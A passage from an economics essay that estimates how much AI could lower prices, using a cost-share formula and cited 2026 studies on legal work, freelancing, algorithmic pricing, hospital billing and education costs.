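How far AI could lower a lawyer's fee, or any other price, depends on four numbers: the share of the product's cost that goes on a certain kind of work, the part of that work AI can do, the saving on that part, and pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches buyers. Multiplying them gives the fall in price:

fall in price = cost share × part AI can do × saving on that part × pass-through

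Suppose AI can do 60% of office work, halves the cost of that part, and sellers pass on the whole saving. If office work makes up 25% of the cost of a sofa, the sofa gets 7.5% cheaper (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5). If office work makes up 80% of the cost of a legal document, the document gets 24% cheaper. If sellers keep half the saving, the prices fall by 3.75% and 12% instead.

The 60% and 50% are assumptions. A 50% saving is also harder to reach than it sounds, because it has to be what remains after subtracting the cost of the AI and of the time people spend checking its work. If a lawyer used to spend four hours drafting and now spends two correcting an AI's draft, the saving is less than 50% after paying for the software.

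Because these numbers are multiplied together, a price stays roughly the same if any one of them is low. For example, Levchin's 80% saving on new features at Affirm would hardly change what borrowers pay if those features were a small part of the company's costs.

### Where the costs are

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, give average cost shares for 61 private US industries. They rank sectors by how widely firms use AI and treat the top quarter as AI-intensive. In 2022 and 2023, sales revenue went to the following:

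| Share of sales revenue | AI-intensive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of workers with a degree | 28.1% | 13.5% |
| Pay of workers without a degree | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| Bought-in services | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Materials and energy | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| Capital | 28.5% | 19.5% |

Graduates' pay is a rough proxy for the cost of office work, and other workers' pay for the cost of physical work. The proxy is rough because some graduates, such as surgeons, do physical work, and many clerks have no degree. The next table uses the same assumptions as before (60% automated, half the cost saved, full pass-through). It also allows for cheaper supplies, assuming that service suppliers have the same cost structure as AI-intensive industries and that materials and energy suppliers have the same cost structure as the other industries.

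| What AI or robots take over | Price fall, AI-intensive industries | Price fall, other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Office work in the firm itself | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| Office work in the firm and its direct suppliers | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Office and physical work in the firm and its direct suppliers | 14.1% | 13.8% |

AI that does only office work would lower prices most in industries that sell information, such as legal advice, accounting or software. Physical goods would also get cheaper, but by less, because more of their cost comes from materials, energy and manual work. This would nearly reverse the historical pattern, in which goods became cheaper while services became more expensive.

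The falls are also small compared with those in electronics. The television price index fell by around 13% a year for two decades. Spread over ten years, a fall of 11.3% is about 1.2% a year, and a fall of 7.1% is about 0.7% a year. With reductions that small, a product whose price would otherwise have risen 3% a year would still get more expensive by about 2% a year.

### What robots would change

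The difference between the two groups of industries almost disappears in the last row of the table. Robots would help manufacturers, farms and builders most, because these industries do more physical work themselves and buy materials that other people have dug up, processed and moved.

That row is much more speculative than the others. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) refers to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution improved human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years, but not our ability to do chess or algebra. AI that can draft a contract may therefore still be worse than a teenager at clearing a table.

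Car plants are the obvious precedent, since robots have long done much of their welding and painting, but cars did not fall in price the way computers did. According to Jones and Tonetti, the productivity of labour and capital combined grew by only 1.7% a year in the motor vehicle industry between 1987 and 2017, compared with 12.8% a year in computers and electronics.

Some recent evidence suggests that automation is reducing manual work. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, studied Italian firms with at least 50 employees, using a survey question that counted robotics as a form of AI. Firms that adopted AI later employed fewer blue-collar and more white-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment. The 2024 survey does not separate robots from chatbots, so the results don't show how much robots reduce costs.

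Physical industries are also slow to adopt AI. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues surveyed around 6,000 firms and found that few in construction, accommodation or transport made significant use of AI in late 2025.

### The work that is left over

The formula gives a one-time fall in price. Any further fall depends on how the part of the cost that AI has not affected changes.

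For example, a legal document might cost $1,000. Of this, $480 (80% × 60%) pays for work AI can do, and $520 pays for everything else, such as meeting the client, deciding what the contract should achieve and renting the office. In the first year, AI does that work for $240. This example assumes that the whole $240 is an AI bill, which then falls by 80% a year, while the other costs rise by 3% a year along with wages.

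| Year | Work AI can do | Everything else | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $480 | $520 | $1,000 | |
| 1 | $240 | $520 | $760 | −24% |
| 2 | $48 | $536 | $584 | −23% |
| 3 | $10 | $552 | $561 | −4% |
| 4 | $2 | $568 | $570 | +2% |
| 5 | under $1 | $585 | $586 | +3% |

By the fourth year, the document's price is rising again, even though AI is still getting cheaper as fast as before. If part of the $240 paid for a lawyer's time for checking, the price would stop falling sooner and at a higher level. The price can keep falling only if AI takes over more of the remaining work.

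Economists call the tasks that still need people weak links or bottlenecks. A 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the automation of one task after another. According to Jones and Tonetti, bottlenecks in that model can hold back growth as long as any remain, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti's own model adds machines that keep improving at each task they have taken over. Output *Y* depends on the amounts *Yᵢ* of all the tasks that go into it:

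*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks rather than products. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, in line with the low values most studies find for capital and labour. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if one task's output is unlimited. With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.3, unlimited output of one raises the total by only 35% if output of the other stays the same.

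The table shows a slightly smaller price fall for the legal document than this would give, because it assumes that AI's work cannot replace any of the rest. With σ at 0.3, the lawyer could use extra AI work to save some of her own time. Free AI would then lower the original $1,000 price by up to 61%, compared with 48% under fixed proportions. For the first-year saving of 50%, the difference is small (25% against 24%).

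Jones and Tonetti also applied the model to American data. They found that replacing a worker with a machine saves little at first if firms switch as soon as the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. AI may save more at the moment of the switch if it advances in jumps, because a firm could then go straight from a paralegal to a system that costs half as much.

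The other result is that 87% of productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines and people improving at their historical rates. Improving the machines that do a fixed list of tasks soon leads to the problem shown in the table above.

These estimates are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they themselves call heroic. But a simpler statistic supports the same conclusion. Computers' share of business income rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When something gets very cheap, it tends to become a small part of costs, so further price cuts matter less.

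*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones's comparison that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

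The main disagreement is over how long humans will still be needed to decide which matrix to invert, which may not be long. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two camps differ largely in how seriously they take bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner than they allow.

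The dispute over prices is about the second number in the formula, the share of office work that AI can do. If AI could do 95% of the office work in the legal document instead of 60%, at almost no cost, the document's price would fall by 76% instead of 48%. Given how much research and coding AI already does, 60% looks too low for law or software in the long run. It is probably still too high for a plumber's paperwork, which includes a lot of talking to customers in person.

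### Cheap air conditioners and costly repairs

The same limit applies to Danco's air conditioners, which have become cheap to buy but expensive to repair. Danco also cites Andreessen's example that hanging a flat-screen television over a hole in the wall may now cost less than paying someone to repair the wall.

Suppose a repair costs $400, with 15% going to scheduling and billing, 25% to parts and 60% to the technician. If AI does 60% of the scheduling and billing at half the cost, it produces a one-time saving of $18, or 4.5%. If the technician's pay rises by 3% a year, this alone adds 1.8% a year to the bill and cancels the saving in about two and a half years. The saving would disappear sooner if data centres were bidding for the same technicians.

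In his article, Danco is optimistic that people will pay more for dog walkers and repairs because AI has made them richer. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies and so has an interest in that prediction. The arithmetic of the repair bill doesn't depend on the prediction, and would hold even if the gains from AI went to a few shareholders and most households could no longer afford the technician.

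A price could also stay high for years and then drop suddenly. Danco quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's speculation about jobs that take years of training. Once AI can do 99% of such a job, pay for the people who do the last 1% would keep rising until AI can do that part too, and then collapse. If he is right, a steady or even rising price is weak evidence that AI will never lower it.

### How fast is AI itself getting cheaper?

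*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, or by 80% to 90%. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

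Korinek and McKelvey's figure, 94% a year, is slightly higher. Both figures could be too high for ordinary work, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Epoch AI also regards its earlier price series as weak evidence, partly because the series did not account for models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists that series among the group's most popular work of the year.

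Prices per token have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a roughly 600-fold decline between 2020 and 2026, and estimated that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a fall of about 47% a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (about 36% a year). These declines are probably slower than Epoch's estimate because the models within each tier also improved.

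The best models have not clearly become cheaper. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that list prices for flagship models fell at first and then rose again, and that budget models had also become more expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that prices were still falling for cheap and mid-range models, while flagship prices held steady or fell more slowly. Anthropic, for example, cancelled a planned price increase for its Claude Sonnet 5 model from $2 to $3 per million input tokens. A firm that always buys the newest model may therefore see its AI bill rise, while one that is content with last year's capabilities pays a fraction of what it used to.

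For most products, neither trend has much direct effect on the price. If AI makes up 2% of a product's cost, a 90% fall in the price of AI lowers the total cost by 1.8%. A second 90% fall lowers it by less than 0.2%.

Cheaper AI matters more when it makes a new use worthwhile. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can initially rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a programmer would charge $2,000 for the same job, nobody would use the AI at $50,000 or $5,000, but at $500 the price of the job could fall by 75%. So even if the price of AI fell steadily, customers would see sudden price drops, one job at a time.

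### Translation, writing and coding

Such falls should appear first in freelance work, because clients buy it one job at a time and can easily switch. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes agencies that stopped asking freelancers to translate from scratch and now pay them to correct machine translations. The clearest figure is for subtitling, where Petr Čermoch, who translates television programmes into Czech, said one big agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50.

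That is a 70% fall in what the agency pays a translator per minute of video. A translator who corrects text 3.3 times as fast as she used to translate it would earn the same per hour as before. The figure comes from one translator and one agency, and it does not show what the agency charges the broadcaster. Subtitles are such a small part of the cost of a television programme that viewers would hardly notice even if the agency passed on the whole saving.

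*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes how the savings from AI move from worker to client. A freelancer who starts using AI early can charge the old price for a job that now takes half as long. Once clients also know the tools, they expect to pay for the shorter time. The study recommends that researchers look at what clients pay as well as how fast people work.

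Most research has counted jobs rather than measured prices. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study in which postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. Another study it describes found lower earnings among freelance artists, even highly skilled ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that demand for freelance writing and translation shrank faster than the number of freelancers, which increased competition.

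More competition for fewer jobs should lower rates, but earnings also fall when there is less work at the same rates. Some of the missing clients presumably now write their own text with a chatbot. Their saving goes unrecorded, like the tenant's saving on legal advice.

Hourly rates, even when recorded, can miss a change in the price of a finished project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compared AI-related jobs on the freelance site Upwork with other jobs. After adjustment, posted hourly rates differed by only about 1.5%, but the AI-related contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Because the comparison is between AI-related jobs and other jobs, it can't show whether the same piece of code has become cheaper.

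Average rates can rise because AI has taken over the lower-priced work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) derives this effect for law firms. Suppose a firm bills 50 hours of routine work at $200 and 50 hours of difficult work at $600, an average of $400. AI then takes over 30 of the routine hours. The average rate for the remaining 70 hours is about $486, which is 21% higher, though neither of the firm's rates has changed. Statistics based on average hourly fees would show legal work becoming more expensive while many clients were paying less.

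### Who keeps the saving?

How much of a cost saving reaches customers depends mainly on competition. If every firm in a competitive market gets the same saving, none can keep it for long, because rivals will undercut any firm that doesn't lower its price. If only one firm gets the saving, it can set its price just below its rivals' costs and keep most of the saving.

A monopolist whose costs fall has some reason to cut its price, since it can then sell more, but it won't pass on the whole saving. Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P*, and each unit costs *c* to make. The most profitable price is (100 + *c*) ÷ 2. If the cost falls from $40 to $20, the price falls from $70 to $60, so buyers get half the saving. The fraction would be different with other demand curves.

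Firms increasingly let algorithms set their prices. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated two sellers whose algorithms learned to set prices by trial and error, and then cut both sellers' costs. In the basic case, one seller's price fell by 56% of the cut and the other's by 44%. The simulation tested only one size of cost cut, and real markets have more sellers and pickier customers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that firms will pass on all of their savings, even where two of them compete.

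The Kansas City Fed has tried to measure how many firms use AI to set prices by searching for job advertisements that recruit people to build such systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) summarises related research in which firms that adopted AI pricing saw faster growth in sales, employment and markups. That may only be because successful firms are more likely to hire such people. But if the tools do help a firm find out how much each customer will pay, AI could both lower its costs and raise its markup.

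*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* describes another way AI could raise markups, using a model of law firms. A premium firm that doesn't use AI adds a markup of 1 ÷ λ to its costs, where λ measures how sharply its clients' demand falls when the price rises by a dollar. Suppose λ is 0.01 for half its business and 0.005 for the other half. The average is 0.0075, so the best markup is about $133. If cheaper firms that use AI win all the price-sensitive business, λ falls to 0.005 and the best markup on the rest rises to $200. The model does not predict this for every premium firm, because one that adopts AI also has lower costs.

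The Italian firms that Ropele and Tagliabracci studied seem to be sharing the gains from AI between owners and customers. Firms that adopted AI became more productive and more profitable, and they planned smaller price increases than other firms. In a shorter summary of the work, Ropele and Tagliabracci add that labour costs per unit of output stayed broadly stable, so the profits did not come from pay cuts. Only about 11% of firms used AI in 2024, so most adopters had competitors without it and little need to pass on much of their gains to customers. They may pass on more as those competitors adopt AI too.

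### Have prices fallen where firms use AI?

The US industry evidence is mixed. Highfill and Samuels found that in 2022 and 2023, output prices rose by 2.3% a year in AI-intensive industries and by 5.6% a year elsewhere. Prices were already rising more slowly in AI-intensive industries before 2022, but after allowing for this, the difference was still about 2.3 percentage points a year.

AI is unlikely to have caused much of that difference. AI-intensive industries would have had to save about 8% of their graduates' pay every year to lower prices by 2.3% a year through office work alone, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. The breakdown of costs also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Labour accounted for about half of the slower price growth, but most of that half came from workers without degrees. Their pay pushed up prices much faster than before in other industries, while AI-intensive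 industries employ few of them. AI-intensive industries also buy few materials, which helped hold down their prices when materials became expensive. Highfill and Samuels say their results do not establish causality.

Industries whose work consists more of analysis and information processing are more exposed to AI. Abo-Zaid found, however, that after late 2022 their producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster than those of other industries. He suggests that the cost of introducing AI and higher markups outweighed any savings.

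One study measures AI use and the other measures exposure to AI, but the difference in the years they cover may explain more of the conflict between their results. Goods prices rose faster than service prices during the inflation of 2021 and 2022, and more slowly afterwards. Industries that employ many office workers mostly sell services. Their prices would therefore seem to rise more slowly than other prices in a study centred on 2022, and faster in a study of the following years, even if AI had no effect on prices.

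The European evidence is also mixed. *AI and Inflation* (Swedroe, 2026) summarises research by Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski on 24 EU countries. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, producer-price inflation was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower on average. The effect was strongest in services, as expected from the cost shares, and absent where few firms used AI. But Ferrando and colleagues found that firms making significant use of AI expected to raise their prices over the next year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. The expectations of occasional and moderate users did not differ from those of non-users.

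Even if AI saves these firms money, they may charge more because they are selling better products or recovering what they spent on AI. Heavy users made up just 7% of the firms and also expected faster sales growth, so some may simply have been doing well. They did not expect slower growth in wages or supply costs.

Most firms have so far saved too little from AI to pass much on to customers. *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. In a note to clients in the spring of 2026, quoted by Axios, David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management wrote that most companies had probably not yet saved much with the newest models, and were even less likely to have passed savings on to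 consumers. If so, the differences of one or two percentage points a year between American industries must have come mostly from something other than AI.

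## Would healthcare and education stay expensive?

Hospitals and colleges do a lot of office work, so AI could save them money, as it could other employers. But patients and students also pay for nursing, supervision and qualifications, which software can't easily supply.

### What the bill pays for

The table shows an invented breakdown of a $10,000 hospital stay, including doctors' fees.

| Part of the stay | Cost | What AI can do now | What stands in its way |
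|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing and other bedside care | $3,500 | Notes and alerts | Needs hands, and often a licence |
| Surgery and other procedures | $1,000 | Planning and reading images | Needs hands and a licence |
| Diagnosis and prescribing | $1,000 | Much of the analysis | The law usually reserves the decision for licensed people |
| Records, billing and insurance | $2,000 | Most routine work | Disputes between hospital and insurer |
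| Drugs, supplies and equipment | $1,500 | Little directly | Factories, materials and patents |
| Building, cleaning and meals | $1,000 | Scheduling | Needs hands |

Suppose again that AI does 60% of the office work at half the cost and the hospital passes on the whole saving. The bill would fall by $600, or 6%. If the law also let AI take over 60% of diagnosis and prescribing at half the cost, the bill would fall by another $300, for a total of 9%. Ordinary price growth of 3% a year would bring the bill back to its original level in a little over three years.

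Colleges have less paperwork to save on. Administration made up about 16% of spending at public colleges in Helland and Tabarrok's figures, so under the same assumptions a year of college would cost 4.8% less. Buildings and equipment made up about 7%, and most of the rest paid for teaching, research and student services. AI can already explain a proof, comment on an essay and mark a problem set, but laboratories, seminars and halls of residence need people on site.

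The law reserves less work for licensed people in education than in medicine, because nobody needs a licence to teach undergraduates. But states decide which institutions may award degrees, and federal student aid goes only to students at accredited colleges.

### Fewer hours per patient or student

The best evidence on staff time comes from trials of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians who used Nabla, one of the two scribes, spent almost 10% less time on notes than the control group, according to 24x7's *Evidence grows AI scribe accuracy concerns remain*. In another randomised trial, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion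 in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

Heavy users of AI scribes may save a little more time. Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a non-randomised study in which clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour day and saw one extra patient a week.

These savings are far smaller than the two to four hours a day that the head of Providence reported for some physicians. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) puts savings much lower still, at about two hours per physician per year.

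Twenty-two minutes is about 4.5% of an eight-hour day. If doctors spent all the saved time seeing more patients, and their time made up 20% of the bill, the cost per patient would fall by about 0.9%, before paying for the software. But doctors may prefer to go home earlier. Both trials also found signs of less burnout, which is a benefit, but it lowers prices only if it helps hospitals keep staff they would otherwise have to replace.

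Colleges face a similar choice. If AI halves the time an instructor spends marking, the instructor can teach more students, which lowers the cost per student, or give the same students more attention without lowering that cost. American schools have mostly chosen more attention in the past. Small classes also attract applicants, so a college that used AI to enlarge its classes might have to cut its price to keep its applicants.

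### Renewing a prescription for $4

Patients could also get cheaper care outside the clinic, if the law allows it. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, but it did not license the AI as a doctor. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients.

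The AI system in Utah's pilot can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) lists a $4 service fee.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09). The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

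Suppose a doctor would charge $40 to renew a prescription, and the AI, at $4 per request, eventually handles 72% of requests alone and sends the rest to a doctor. The average cost would then be $4 + 0.28 × $40 = $15.20, or 62% less. That saving isn't possible while physicians check every case. Patients whose clinics used to renew prescriptions by message for free would pay $4 more, and the price of the drug itself wouldn't change for anyone.

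Patients who would otherwise have run out of medicine could become healthier, but they would also buy more medicine. The pilot could therefore improve health and lower the price of a renewal while raising total drug spending.

It is uncertain whether the arrangement will spread. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the service should require access to a patient's existing health record. This would give the system more information, but it would also make a cheap outside service dependent on the records of the clinics it competes with.

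### A tutor is not a degree

No comparable law stops a student from learning calculus from a chatbot. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, about a tenth of average net tuition at a public four-year college. Colleges would already be in serious trouble if tuition paid only for explanations. But students also want a degree that employers recognise, so they pay for the chatbot on top of tuition.

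Private tutoring is more exposed to competition from AI because families buy it by the hour and it doesn't lead to a qualification. A family that pays $60 a week for 30 weeks spends $1,800 a year. Switching to the chatbot would cut that by 87%, but the chatbot is an equal substitute only if the child uses it and learns as much, which a human tutor helps to ensure.

Trials of AI tutors usually measure learning, so a good result is evidence that teaching has improved but tells us little about whether it will be cheaper. Suppose a trial found that students with an AI tutor learned a year's physics in nine months. The college would save money only if it taught them with fewer staff or let them finish sooner. A degree that took three years instead of four, at the same yearly price, would cost 25% less in tuition and get the student into work a year earlier. If the college kept the four-year timetable,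 students would learn more for the same money.

Tuition at a school built around AI depends on how many adults it still employs, what else it offers and how much parents will pay, as well as on the cost of the software. Tuition could therefore stay high even if the software taught well and students got good exam results.

### Will AI cut the paperwork?

American medicine looks like a good place to save on administration. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth projects savings of nearly $1 billion from AI in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA about $400 million. Together, those savings would equal about 0.5% of the $266 billion.

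AI may not make this administrative work cheaper, because much of it consists of disputes between two sides that are both buying AI. In prior authorisation, for example, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Each round of paperwork costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or clinic $20 to $30, or about $70 combined. If AI halves that to $35 a round, but automated objections and replies raise the number of rounds from one to three, the combined cost rises from $70 to $105.

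Participants at a workshop the institute held in January 2026 described such "bot wars". They included insurers, hospitals, technology firms and officials, who have a stake in the issue, and their accounts are not measurements. The institute concluded that AI may lower costs for each organisation but has not lowered them for the system as a whole.

Approval rules also save insurers money, as much as 5% of medical and drug spending by one estimate. An AI that writes more persuasive approval requests could therefore raise spending on treatment by more than it cuts the cost of paperwork. Some of the extra treatment would be useful, since insurers sometimes wrongly refuse care. Patients or their doctors appeal only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but 82% of those appeals succeed.

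Deciding a request for insurance approval during the patient's visit would avoid the exchange between provider and insurer. In a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic, the insurance services company Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own figures, and the method is hard to extend because insurers have different rules, which AI can read quickly but can't make them agree on. Four large American insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedures between them, but all four require it for only 3% of those procedures.

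### More complete bills

AI scribes can also raise the bill. American clinics charge for a visit according to its recorded complexity, with level 5 the highest. Suppose a level 4 visit costs $130 and a level 5 visit costs $180. If more detailed notes move a visit from level 4 to level 5, the patient and insurer pay 38% more for the same consultation, though neither fee has changed. A price index that tracks each fee separately would show no inflation.

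A study of 1,565 physicians at UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, compared those who adopted an AI scribe with those who did not. Adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units, the measure that largely sets what Medicare pays, and saw 2.8% more patients a week. Roughly half of the increase in billing therefore came from seeing more patients, and the rest came from billing about 2.9% more per visit (1.058 ÷ 1.028). Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims.

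Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that the extra revenue from AI scribes was $3,044 per physician a year at Medicare rates, but that the researchers could not tell whether physicians had provided more services or only recorded them more fully. The study covered one health system, and TechTarget notes that the adopters were volunteers, who may differ from other physicians.

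Vendors report much higher figures. The Peterson institute quotes a report on one vendor's product in which revenue rose by $1,004 per provider a month, about $12,000 a year. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, which could explain some of the difference, but vendors also have a strong incentive to publicise the customers whose revenue rose most.

Insurers make the largest claims. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) studied hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025 in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, a paper for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. Hospitals receive more money for an admission with complications. The share of such admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

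To check whether patients were really sicker, Wennberg and colleagues compared diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth with blood transfusions, a common treatment for it:

| Hospitals | Anaemia diagnoses, 2022 | Anaemia diagnoses, 2025 | Transfusions, 2022 | Transfusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnoses grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

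Some of the rise may be overdue. The hospitals where the diagnosis grew fast had started at about half the rate of the others, so they had probably been missing cases, and mild anaemia doesn't always need a transfusion. But their rate then rose well above that of the others. One insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and fewer than 20% of the maternity cases it checked met the clinical criteria. The insurer picked that system because it was an extreme outlier, so the result can't be generalised to other hospitals.

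Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of this, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding from any cause. They did not measure which hospitals used AI, and they link AI to the more intensive coding only by timing. Earlier studies found hospitals coding more intensively from 2012 to 2019, before generative AI products existed, so AI may be speeding up an existing trend.

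Hospitals dispute the insurers' reading. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the treatment of simpler cases outside hospital, which leaves hospitals with sicker patients. These explanations are plausible for admissions as a whole, but ageing can hardly explain an eightfold rise in anaemia among new mothers at one system in two years.

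A more sympathetic explanation for the higher bills is that doctors used to undercharge, though correcting this would still raise bills. Trilliant Health, a data company, examined outpatient billing from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Visits shifted towards higher-priced billing codes at all six (HLTH, 2026). In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant researcher says this probably means that providers had been billing for less care than they gave, perhaps because of poor notes or fear of fraud charges.

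In dollars, the effect so far looks modest. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs* estimated in March 2026 that $2.3 billion of spending nationwide may be tied to AI-enabled coding. That is less than 1% of the estimated waste from administrative complexity. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports a later analysis that put the cost at about $942 million over two years.

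More complete billing also has a limit, because a hospital can't code more than 100% of its admissions as complex. It could raise bills quickly for a few years and then stop raising them. Insurers are already responding by lowering the codes on some claims or paying less for them. If they cut fees for all hospitals, those with AI may earn about as much as they did before, while small and rural hospitals without it lose money.

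Actuaries expect the pressure on medical costs to continue for now. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, reported by DHI, nearly 70% of actuaries ranked AI documentation and coding tools among the top three cost drivers. PwC projected medical cost growth of 9% for 2027. Insurers use such forecasts to set premiums, so families could pay for the expected increase before anyone knows whether it will happen.

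### More treatment

When care becomes cheaper, the amount provided can also rise. The investor Bob Kocher argues in Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) that American medicine is already very good at producing billable services and AI will make it better at this. He adds that much of the investment goes to managing revenue and developing drugs that may be promising but expensive.

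Whether healthcare stays expensive depends heavily on payment rules. Suppose an AI reads a scan for $1 and the insurer pays $50 per reading. A clinic paid for each service has a reason to order more scans, while one paid a fixed sum per patient has a reason to use the AI only where it replaces something more expensive. Shryock (2026), in *How should health care pay for clinical AI?*, reports a similar warning from the Peterson institute that current payment models could make clinical AI either a cheaper form of care or a new source of inflation.

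Extra treatment raises spending without necessarily raising prices, and it may be worth the money. The 2.8% increase in patients at UCSF presumably included some who would otherwise have waited. The total effect of scribes on American health spending is still unknown, but the University of Minnesota School of Public Health is studying it nationwide.

### Higher pay for the people who remain

AI could also raise the cost of care through the Baumol effect if it raised pay in other industries. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) found that employment in health and social care had already grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023.

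In the hypothetical hospital stay, nursing and procedures cost $4,500. If AI raised pay for this work by an extra 1% a year, the bill would grow by an extra $45 in the first year, and after about 13 years the added cost would cancel out the $600 saved on paperwork. The Baumol effect acts more slowly than a change in billing, but it has no natural limit.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put this mechanism into a model of the European Union, where taxes pay for most health care and education. One sector produces market goods and services. The other produces public services, including hospitals, schools and government administration. AI moves tasks from people to machines in both. The cost of public services relative to market output is:

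relative cost = (wage ÷ cost of a machine doing the same work)^*g*

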